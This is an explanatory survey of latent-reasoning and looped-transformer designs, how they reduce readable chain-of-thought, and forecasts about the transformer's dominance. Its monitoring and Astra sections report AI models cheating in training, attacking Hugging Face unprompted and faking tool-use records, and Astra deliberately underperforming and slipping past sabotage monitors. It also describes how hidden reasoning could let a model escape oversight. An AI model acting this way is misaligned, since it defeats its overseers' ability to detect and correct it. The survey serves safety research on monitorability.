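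Hao and colleagues had a different explanation for the ProsQA result. They interrupted the model after one or two vectors, made it continue in words, and looked at the probabilities of the possible next steps. In one puzzle, the most probable step after the first vector was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second vector, it was a category on a different branch, at 0.87. They concluded that a vector can hold several possible paths at once, so the model can search them in parallel, whereas a model that writes in words must commit to one.

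Later work found that the trained model hardly used its vectors on this task. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports removing them and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. This changed at most 1.0% of predictions, both in GPT-2 and in three newer models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) also concludes that Coconut can solve ProsQA without any reasoning steps, and notes that the original demonstration forced the model to keep reasoning in words when it could have just answered. Parallel search may still be possible. The same paper cites evidence that models trained from scratch to reason in vectors search in parallel on ProsQA, while fine-tuned ones like the original don't. It's unclear whether this holds for networks of more than two layers.

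The evidence on whether people can decode the vectors is mixed. Researchers can apply the model's final step to a vector to see which tokens the model would have favoured. On mathematics problems, Hao and colleagues found that the first vector often decoded to intermediate results of the calculation, and *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* confirms that this method can reveal reasoning steps encoded in the vectors. But *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes Coconut's vectors as placeholders with little interpretable content, reporting that disturbing them barely affected the model's answers and that they tended to pick up superficial shortcuts in the data. The choice of task may explain the disagreement, since a vector need not contain anything readable if the model can do the task without it.

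Other groups have reproduced Coconut but have not confirmed the explanation for its best result. They have also used only small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used Coconut versions of models with up to four billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a competitive general-purpose model that reasons this way.

### Looping before each word

A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, still produces ordinary tokens but does more computation before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It works like this:

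1. Two opening layers convert the text into vectors, e.
2. The model fills a state, s₀, with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers, R, updates the state again and again, reading e each time: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).
4. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The model has only eight layers, but with 32 loops the text passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132. The looping resembles the outer loop of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, applied to every token of a text. Huginn chooses among 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits. The state it passes from loop to loop has 5,280 numbers for each position, or 84,480 bits at 16 bits per number. Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, averaging 32, so that users could later choose how many to run.

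The first two large training runs failed. In the first, the vectors for all the words in a text became almost identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the looping state, and 32 loops did no better than one. The third run succeeded after changes to the normalisation and the learning rate.

On GSM8K, the finished model scored 34.8% with 32 loops and 0% with one. The prompts included worked solutions, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8K, about five times the twin's 1.8%. On SciQ, a test of scientific facts, its score was only about a tenth higher, at 80.6% against 73.2%. The two models had the same number of weights, but the looped model did more computation, using 132 layers to the twin's eight, so the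 comparison can't show whether looping is better than adding ordinary layers.

Huginn compares less well with OLMo-2, an open transformer, though the comparison is rough. Geiping and colleagues estimated that training Huginn took about as much computation per token as training a transformer with 32 billion parameters. Huginn trained on 0.8 trillion tokens and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on four trillion, so the two used similar amounts of computation overall. OLMo-2 scored 61.9% on the same mathematics test, and 60.6% on the MMLU exam questions to Huginn's 31.4%. But OLMo-2 had better data, and Huginn was an academic project with only one chance at a large training run, so this comparison doesn't show which architecture is better either.

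Loops also take time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each loop is another pass through the block, and that standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for each one. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could reuse a small store of these without doing worse in a test of conversation, but the loops still take extra time. Developers of later models have settled on far fewer loops. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with three billion parameters that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that more than two passes barely improved the model and made training much slower.

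### What a safety monitor would lose

Korbak and colleagues valued written reasoning because models often state their intentions in it. Models that cheated in training or sabotaged a task have first written things like "Let's hack", and a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch more misbehavior than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

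The hope that this will keep working rests on three premises:

- The worst things an AI system could do, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, need long and careful planning.
- A transformer can't plan at length without writing some of the plan down.
- People can understand what it writes, because it learned to write from human text.

Latent reasoning would remove the second premise, since a model could plan in vectors and write only harmless text.

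The first premise is uncertain even for today's models. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. The attack on Hugging Face made one analyst more worried about this. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, points out that the models had faked records of their tool use. A model that can do that needs only enough hidden reasoning to start faking records, not enough to work out a complete escape plan, because it can then do the rest of its thinking somewhere the monitor doesn't cover.

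Researchers at Google DeepMind found direct evidence for the second premise. They set tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning, then asked the models to hide what they were doing from a monitor. The models struggled to do so, though with enough training they could probably learn to hide information in innocent-looking text.

Translating vectors back into words would be a poor substitute for readable reasoning. *Reflections on Neuralese* notes that nobody has a bilingual text to learn from, so earlier researchers trained translators to guess the situation that produced a message. In one experiment, two AI agents looked at the same pair of bird pictures, and one had to tell the other which bird was marked with a star. A translator could learn what their messages meant by predicting the starred bird. But a model asked for secure code could think either "I will write this faithfully"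 or "I will deceive the user", and such a translator could translate both the same way because the request is the same.

### How much reasoning fits between words?

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified the second premise with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can perform without passing through something a person can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the results. By this count, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9.

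Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, has a depth of at most 4,490 in the version with one billion parameters and at most 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The upper limit is only 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. The next table shows how depth grows in other designs, leaving out constant factors. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the model's vectors and n the number of latent thoughts.

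| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with Coconut-style reasoning | n × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | No fixed limit |

If Gemma 3 1B reasoned through 1,000 vectors, its limit would rise from about 4,500 steps to about 4.5 million. Looping is much milder, because a readable token still appears after a set number of loops, so running all the layers twice only about doubles the depth. (Mamba is recurrent, but it stays well below the limit in the table because a processor can merge its updates.)

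The measure has two weaknesses. It shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows, which may be much more than a trained model does, and it depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that an inspector can apply before training begins. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if its developers haven't since added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens stand for. Coconut's vectors fail this test even when researchers can decode them. A chain of thought passes even if later training has turned it into gibberish, so the measure detects changes of architecture but misses other ways text can become unreadable. By this rule, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, roughly in line with their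 number of layers.

Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger of Anthropic suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 operations in a row bypass it. Roger counted operations more coarsely than Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400 in a row, so a model of that depth could loop about 250 times within the limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute replied that this limit is far too high. Experts in circuit complexity whom Irving consulted thought that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

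Some rough measurements support Irving. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on the research, open models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without writing anything down. The author isn't confident of the exact figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

### The case for latent reasoning

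*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, another LessWrong post, defends the opposite view, although its author thinks the main point is about 80% likely to be false. The author expects heavy training to make written reasoning unreadable before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. One reason is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give acceptable answers also changes how it reasons. Reasoning in vectors looks nothing like an answer, so this training might affect it less. Each vector might also hold a complete thought, which could be easier to decode than a thought spread over many tokens that influence one another.

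The prediction about written reasoning has some support, because monitoring became harder in 2026. But a monitor that misses more than it used to can still be useful, so the decline isn't a reason to give up monitoring early. The claim about training pressure is untested. Latent reasoning models also use the same weights for thinking and answering, so training that changes one could still change the other.

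One commenter doubted that the vectors compress whole thoughts. Coconut's training supports this doubt, since nothing in it encourages a vector to summarise the step it replaces. The decoded mathematics steps are the best evidence that vectors do compress thoughts, but those models were small and had first learned from written solutions, so their vectors were likely to resemble words. A larger model that developed its own methods might use vectors that no short phrase can express. Better decoding tools would probably make ordinary models easier to understand too, as *Reflections on Neuralese* argues, so they aren't a reason to prefer latent reasoning.

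### Text that appears all at once

Text diffusion models could change readable reasoning in another way. They produce many tokens together and revise them over several rounds. If people can read the draft after every round, the opaque serial depth is that of a single round. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a draft can be readable without explaining anything. Unlike a chain of thought, which usually sets out an argument in order, a series of drafts may show what changed but not why.

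Google DeepMind examined its own text diffusion model in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) and concluded that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but that future models might not, for example if they are trained with a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results.

### The reports about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, using a method similar to Huginn's. Kahn's Fortune article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (2026), treated this as fact. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published Astra's design, so the claim rests on press reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, called the reporting "confused" but, as Gizmodo noted, did not deny that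 Astra uses recurrent depth. He also said that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Many reactions came before that statement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with Sheffield to develop the depth measure, wrote that it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

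A looped transformer can write a readable chain of thought like any other transformer, and OpenAI monitors Astra's. Some of the alarm came from misunderstanding this. Kahn, for instance, wrongly wrote that a looped transformer's only readable output is its final answer. Raschka points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding layers does, and that any larger model may need fewer written steps for the same reason. If Pachocki's figure is right, ordinary growth could have produced a model with as much hidden depth as Astra.

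After Pachocki's statement, Greenblatt raised a better objection. A developer can't easily deepen an ordinary transformer after training it, but the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI has kept low for now. This is possible in Huginn, whose users choose the number of loops and can go well beyond the average used in training. Geiping and colleagues also found that Huginn could start work on each token from the final state of the previous one, without further training. That would let hidden reasoning continue from one token to the next, which ordinary looping doesn't allow.

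It's less clear that anyone would gain by increasing the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written survey of the research, which lists 32 loops for Huginn, four for a later model called Ouro and two for Loopie, the largest, with 20 billion parameters. If that pattern continues in much bigger models, there may be little reason to loop hundreds of times. The post's own guess is that Astra uses three or four loops.

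Other critics worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also questioned OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked for an industry standard. A week later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested a possible standard, under which companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and outside evaluators would check the figures. The evaluators could rely on staff interviews and a way for employees to report false claims, so companies wouldn't have to hand over their designs.

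### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a fictional American company adopt neuralese in March 2027. The company's model sends vectors from its last layers back to its first as it works through a text, so it can reason at length without writing anything down.

That date is still three months away. Even if the reports about Astra are accurate, looping a few times before each token falls well short of what the scenario describes, because no vector replaces the written reasoning between tokens. Sheffield and colleagues mention a closer match, a 2026 research design called the full-bandwidth transformer. It can pass an unreadable state through an entire text, but no leading developer appears to have said it uses anything similar.

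Companies have also shown some reluctance to give up readable reasoning. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe "a tentative industry consensus" on the importance of written reasoning. They lead safety work at Google DeepMind and credit their own team with helping to create that consensus, so they may overestimate its strength. They are also preparing for models without a chain of thought that people can monitor.

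### Less readable text from the same architecture

Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not the model loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, says Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text and thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor when nobody asks it to misbehave.

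The overview doesn't mention architecture. Pachocki wrote that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". An outsider can't check this without knowing Astra's design, but it is plausible, since training can also make reasoning harder to monitor. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed several ways this could happen. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning legible. A penalty for long reasoning can teach it to leave out important steps. If developers penalize a model for writing bad thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them while still acting on them.

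*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, rewards that don't match what developers want. It also lists accidents in which the system that grades a model's answers was also given the model's chain of thought. That can train a model to write reasoning that scores well, even if its developers didn't intend this.

OpenAI has committed to not training directly on the chains of thought of its leading reasoning models. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI before Astra's release, proposed tracking how well models can control their written reasoning, as an early warning that they might learn to hide it. Control was then low enough that they saw little immediate risk. By September it had risen, and Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6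 Astra debuts* (2026). The options Pachocki mentioned included getting models to write down more of their reasoning and monitoring their internal activity directly, which wouldn't depend on the text.

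## How often does a new architecture win, and was the transformer noticed when it did?

No architecture announced since 2017 has replaced the transformer as the standard design for language models. Alignment researchers seem to have paid little attention to the transformer when it appeared. They were far more interested in AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced four months later. They began to take language models more seriously in 2019, mainly because of the results OpenAI got by making one bigger. Any particular new design probably has less than a 1% chance of becoming the standard, but developers adopt parts of new designs much more often.

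### A result about translation

Vaswani and colleagues posted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017. Its abstract is mainly about machine translation, where the new network scored higher than earlier ones and took much less time to train. In Google's August announcement, Uszkoreit (2017, in *Transformer*) called the design particularly well suited to understanding language and also led with translation scores.

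Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, covered the transformer paper within days in the newsletter Import AI (Clark (2017)). Clark thought research like this would produce generic building blocks that people could plug into larger models, and told readers to "watch for collisions". That was a good prediction, since transformers now process images and sound as well as text. The item didn't mention safety, though the issue's headline did, because OpenAI and DeepMind had just used human judgements to train an AI system. In June 2017 only that training method looked relevant to safety, but developers later combined it with the transformer to make chatbots.

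AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, was still making news. In July, Clark led *Issue 52* with China's new national AI strategy and called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment".

At the end of the year, a LessWrong user reviewed dozens of papers to help donors choose between AI safety organisations. The reviewer called the human-judgement paper possibly their favourite of 2017. The review also listed other major developments, including AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Nvidia's share price, but it never mentioned the transformer. Because the review was about safety research, the omission is weak evidence of what the reviewer knew. Researchers may also have discussed the transformer privately.

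### What AlphaGo Zero seemed to show

The original AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both jobs and learned without human games. To choose a move, it searched through possible continuations, using the network to decide which were worth exploring. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone, so the network was trained to predict the search's choices, along with the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of playing against itself, the program was superhuman.

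The method also resembled amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, to align AI by repeatedly training a system to imitate a person who has AI assistants. In AlphaGo Zero, the search corresponds to the assisted person. Alignment researchers therefore had a reason to be interested in Go that they didn't have for translation.

The program also revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether one AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected general insights about how to build a mind to matter most. Hanson expected progress to depend on many components and a great deal of specialised knowledge, which no single team could assemble quickly. They used "architecture" to mean the overall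 design of an intelligent system, including how it learns, rather than only the structure of a neural network.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for the first view, for three reasons:

- AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. On Yudkowsky's reading of Hanson, such knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains.
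- One laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple system, without buying specialised parts from other companies.
- In two years, Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond any human. This happened without any AI improving its own design, which Yudkowsky had thought would be the main cause of fast progress.

Yudkowsky admitted losing money by betting against such rapid gains. He also accepted that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate all its own experience, and that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI.

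In an earlier exchange about Go, Hanson had argued that big lumps of innovation are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. He now replied that computer science already had plenty of simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as sorting programs, which order lists far faster than any person can. He argued that finding one more such tool was little evidence of whether a few of them would be enough for general intelligence, because most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that can do many different things, such as the human brain.

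Hanson thought a result like AlphaGo Zero was almost as probable on his view as on Yudkowsky's, so it was little evidence for either. One commenter thought Hanson overstated this, because AlphaGo Zero's general method had replaced parts that people used to design for each game, which is at least some evidence that simple methods can replace complex, hand-designed ones. The commenter seems right, but the evidence was weak because the program could only play Go.

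It also wasn't clear how much of the gain came from the network's design. In DeepMind's ablations, switching to a residual network and merging the two networks each added about 600 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess and Go. A player with a 600-point lead should score about 97% against the other. So the architecture mattered a lot, even in the narrow sense, but learning from self-play, which let the program do without human games, was a change in training.

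A commenter who leaned towards Hanson's view said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Language models later provided much of this evidence, since companies made them far more capable while keeping the same basic design. The evidence is weaker for Yudkowsky's point about one laboratory pulling ahead, because several companies now build competitive models from similar parts. Neither Yudkowsky's post nor Hanson's reply mentioned the transformer.

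### When did safety researchers notice?

OpenAI's first GPT model, a transformer trained to predict text, came out in June 2018. That month, *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (rohinmshah, 2018), an issue of Rohin Shah's weekly digest, listed it by title under AI capabilities, with no summary or comment. The issue's highlights included an agent that followed instructions in a five-by-five grid world.

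In early 2019, Shah's newsletter reported that BERT, a transformer from Google, had "taken over" language processing. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the best models scored within 4.7 percentage points of people. The item was about benchmarks and included no conclusion about safety, but it shows how quickly other researchers had adopted the transformer. Anyone who ignored the original announcement and waited to see what people used would have had a clear signal in less than two years.

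The next issue's highlights included GPT-2. OpenAI had given this model about ten times the parameters and training data of the first GPT, and it set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without being trained on their data. It could also summarise a text if the user added "TL;DR:" at the end. Shah was surprised that a single tenfold increase had achieved so much, and saw strong support for the idea that enough computation and varied data could produce generally capable AI. The issue mentioned the transformer only to explain how GPT-2 kept track of long passages.

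So scale seems to have prompted the change more than architecture did, at least for this well-placed observer. But the two are hard to separate, because Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. An equally large LSTM would probably have been less impressive, so researchers who were surprised by scale were partly reacting to an architecture they had overlooked.

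In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said he was unpleasantly surprised both by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise and by how fast such systems improved with more computation. He came to think that AI might gain abilities quickly without redesigning itself, but he also found it more plausible that AI could remain for a while at a level that was interesting but not superintelligent.

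By the time Mamba appeared in December 2023, transformers were so central that a LessWrong user worried that there were almost no interpretability tools for other architectures.

### Do improvements to the transformer hold up?

Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, re-tested many proposed changes to the transformer using the same code and the same language tasks. The changes included different activation functions, depths and ways of sharing weights across layers, as well as several more radical designs. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either small or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

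That second pattern is a reason to be careful with new results. A design may do well partly because its inventors have spent months adjusting the code and settings around it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who maintains a catalogue of alternatives to standard attention, says of Narang and colleagues' findings that uneven tuning may explain some of the reported gains. A shared test can also be unfair to a new design if the settings suit the ordinary transformer better. Some small changes did last, such as gated activation functions, which performed well in the re-test and are now common in large language models.

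In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of model, including transformers, convolutional designs and networks built only from multilayer perceptrons, at a range of sizes. They found that the best design changed with size. The ordinary transformer wasn't always ahead, but it improved most consistently as it grew. A researcher who could afford to test only small models could therefore have chosen a design that would do worse at the scale companies care about.

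The move to transformers was unusually valuable. An earlier estimate held that training algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930 and attributed most of it to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Their estimate relies on extending trends from small models, but it bears on Hanson's argument about lumps of innovation. Big lumps do seem to be rare, but this one may have contributed more than all the small ones together. Later progress fits Hanson's view better, because Patel and Han found that better data produced larger gains than better recipes between 2019 and 2025.

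### Ninety attempts to fix attention

Most of the designs in Gwern's catalogue try to reduce the computation attention needs on long inputs. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, accepted at most 2,048 tokens. A 256-by-256 image, processed one pixel at a time, is a sequence of 65,536 positions. This is 32 times GPT-3's limit, so full attention would need 1,024 times as many comparisons.

The catalogue lists more than 90 papers. Some of the designs add a memory so the model needn't reprocess everything. Others rearrange the algebra to avoid comparing every pair of positions, or let each position look only at its neighbours and a few distant points. In mid-2023, Gwern judged that none had replaced the standard transformer "in more than a few niches". Meanwhile, engineers had made ordinary attention more efficient. FlashAttention, for example, computes the same result with better use of the processor's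 memory, which made much longer inputs practical and reduced the need for a substitute.

Nothing has replaced the transformer since then either, but several ideas from the catalogue have spread. The catalogue lists S4 and HiPPO, the direct ancestors of Mamba, under miscellaneous tricks, and state-space layers now appear in hybrid models from several large companies. It also includes the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applies the same layers repeatedly, as do Huginn and Nanbeige 4.2. Google's Gemma 3 uses local attention in five of every six layers. A design can therefore look like a failure for years before a descendant succeeds.

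### What counts as winning?

The seven designs whose safety claims drew attention between 2017 and 2026 show how much the answer depends on the definition.

| Design | Replaced the standard design | Partly used in leading or widely deployed models | Established niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | No | No | No |
| Neural ODEs | No | Arguably, through the mathematics of image generators | Yes, scientific modelling |
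| Liquid networks | No | No | Not yet, mainly research on control |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | No | No | Yes, fitting scientific data |
| State-space models | No | Yes, in hybrids | Yes, audio and other long signals |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | No | No | Not yet, mainly research on puzzles |
| Latent reasoning | No | Arguably, if looped layers count | Not yet |

None of the seven architectures replaced the standard design, so the success rate is 0% if success means replacement. If partial use counts as success, the rate is 14%, because one is clearly in partial use, or 43% on a generous count of three. If success means having a niche, the rate is also 43%, because three have one. People who disagree about whether new architectures nearly always fail or often succeed may therefore agree about every fact in the table.

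Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if each design had a 35% chance of replacing the transformer, all seven would fail about 5% of the time. They also aren't a random sample, because they all attracted claims about safety. The newest have had little time to spread. Any fair list of designs announced with striking results in 2017 would have to include the transformer.

Gwern's longer list allows a tighter estimate. If 90 independent attempts all fail, a success rate above about 3% is hard to believe. But many of these attempts were variations on the same idea, so they weren't independent, and a good number were meant only to improve the transformer.

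The chance that some new design will replace the transformer is much higher than the chance that a particular one will. If the standard design for language changes once every ten to fifteen years, which is a guess based on a single change since about 2012, the chance of a change in any one year is roughly 7% to 10%. If researchers publish 20 serious candidates a year, close to the rate at which papers entered Gwern's catalogue, each has on average a 0.5% chance or less. A researcher can therefore reasonably expect the transformer to be replaced eventually while doubting each candidate announced as its replacement.

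### Did the alternatives get a fair chance?

These rates come from a period when nearly all the money went into transformers. Companies have spent years improving the training methods, software and chips for them, while other designs have usually been tested in only a few academic experiments. The results on scale make this imbalance more of a problem, because if the best design changes with size, the rates could miss designs that would have won with a larger budget.

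The transformer's history is evidence against underinvestment as the explanation. It set its translation records with only eight graphics processors, when the established software and expertise favoured recurrent networks. A design with a similar advantage today should be able to show some of it with little compute. NVIDIA also tested state-space models seriously, training them at 8 billion parameters, and ended up with a hybrid. Underinvestment probably explains some failures, but it can't explain the failure of capsule routing, which often made small networks worse.

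In 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument against the view that AI progress will slow down because human-level AI needs a new paradigm (a fundamentally different approach) and such discoveries are rare. He argued that AI companies have been content to scale up what works. If that stopped working, they could all search for a new paradigm at once, and would probably find one if one existed. On this view, the low rate of past discoveries comes from a time when few people were looking hard, so it would be a poor guide to what would happen after scaling stalled.

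Readers debated whether the companies were really holding back. One thought competition already pushed them to explore every promising route. Readers also discussed continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, which some consider the most important ability language models lack. One commenter argued that a model might need to be built for this from the start. Another thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because a company that releases a new model every few months gains little from one that updates itself. If so, continual learning is the kind of research Alexander had in mind, which would become much more attractive if scaling stopped producing gains.

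Alexander's argument is stronger about effort than about timing. More researchers can test more ideas at once, but that doesn't guarantee that a good design exists, and they would still need large training runs to find out which small successes hold up at scale. The argument is also about the chance that at least one new design will succeed. A sudden search would produce many more candidates, so that chance could rise even if each candidate's chance stayed as low as before.

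## How good were the forecasts about new architectures?

Few people have given numerical forecasts about new architectures. Most of these forecasts are about whether the transformer will keep its lead in language, and the forecasters who expected this have been right so far. A LessWrong user who gave a rival line of research a 75% chance of a breakthrough was wrong. Both outcomes are consistent with new designs rarely succeeding, but two outcomes are too few to show who forecasts well.

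### The bet between Frankle and Rush

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet on whether the transformer will last. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that copies the bet, the proposition is that a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027.

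The bet dates from October 2022 or earlier, since the show notes for Potts's interview with Rush that month link to it (Potts 2022, *Podcast episode*). Rush had written guides to both the transformer and S4, the state-space design that preceded Mamba, so he knew a serious challenger to the transformer well. He told Potts that the transformer was obviously useful for translation as soon as it appeared, but that he didn't think he could have foreseen how important it would become in the rest of machine learning.

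It was reasonable to predict that the transformer would be replaced, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of a text's length. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that no algorithm for computing attention can avoid this growth unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the proof doesn't show that an architecture requiring less computation would work as well, and hybrids reduce the computation while keeping some attention.

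In early December 2026, the bet had less than four weeks to run, and the proposition looked almost certain to come true. After the release of GPT-5, Raschka judged in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that transformer-based models were still the best for text and code. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* still described attention as the mechanism behind the current AI revolution. Even if GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers several times, as the press has reported, a transformer with repeated layers is surely transformer-like.

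A dispute is possible because leading companies keep their designs secret. For example, the newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the architecture of those models as undisclosed. If a company revealed that its best model used mostly state-space layers and very little attention, Frankle and Rush would have to decide whether it qualified. Rush has apparently settled the easier case of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative subnetworks. A trader on the Manifold market reports asking him and being told that such a model counts as a transformer if its experts do.

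### The record on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a site where people post probabilities for events and earn points for accuracy. Manifold is a market where people use play money to trade shares in whether an event will happen. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens, so its price serves as the traders' collective estimate of the probability.

Both sites have had questions about whether transformers would still lead at the end of 2025 and at the end of 2026. Barnett posted the Metaculus question about December 2025, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, in 2020. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, set up a Manifold market about the start of 2026. For 1 January 2027, Manifold has its copy of the bet, and Metaculus has a matching question by will_aldred and elifland, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art…*.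 The table shows how the probability of "yes" changed, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Date in question | Site | Probability that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Metaculus | October 2024: 85% (61); January 2025: 87% (62); August 2025: 90% (65); November 2025: 94% (66) |
| Start of 2026 | Manifold | December 2024: 68% (55); December 2025: 97% (70) |
| 1 January 2027 | Metaculus | October 2024: 72% (13); earlier in 2025: 90% (16); October 2025: 98% (19) |
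| 1 January 2027 | Manifold | August 2025: 56% (126); April 2026: 64% (129) |

On the 2027 question, Manifold traders put the chance at 56% in August 2025, when Metaculus forecasters put it at about 92%. The Metaculus question is about "transformer models", and the Manifold one is about transformer-like models. Every transformer is transformer-like, so the Manifold probability should be at least as high as the Metaculus one.

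Neither group was large or very active. With only nineteen forecasters, the difference between 95% and 98% means little. Manifold had more participants, but between August 2025 and April 2026 only three joined, and total trading grew from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money. With so little trading, an outdated price can last for months. One trader did stop betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

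Play money also gives people less reason to correct a price they think is wrong, especially if the bet ties up their funds. A commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* had raised the problem of tied-up funds. At a price of 9%, someone betting against the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had to lock up 91 units to gain nine.

But tied-up funds explain much less of the gap on the 2027 question. In April 2026, a trader could buy a "yes" share for 0.64 units and, if right, make a 56% profit in about nine months. Anyone who believed the Metaculus figure should have found that attractive, even though a large purchase would have pushed up the price.

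Uncertainty about hybrids probably explains some of the rest. One trader asked how the market would treat Jamba, which combines attention and Mamba layers. Another trader thought a combination would count if its added parts weren't breakthroughs in themselves.

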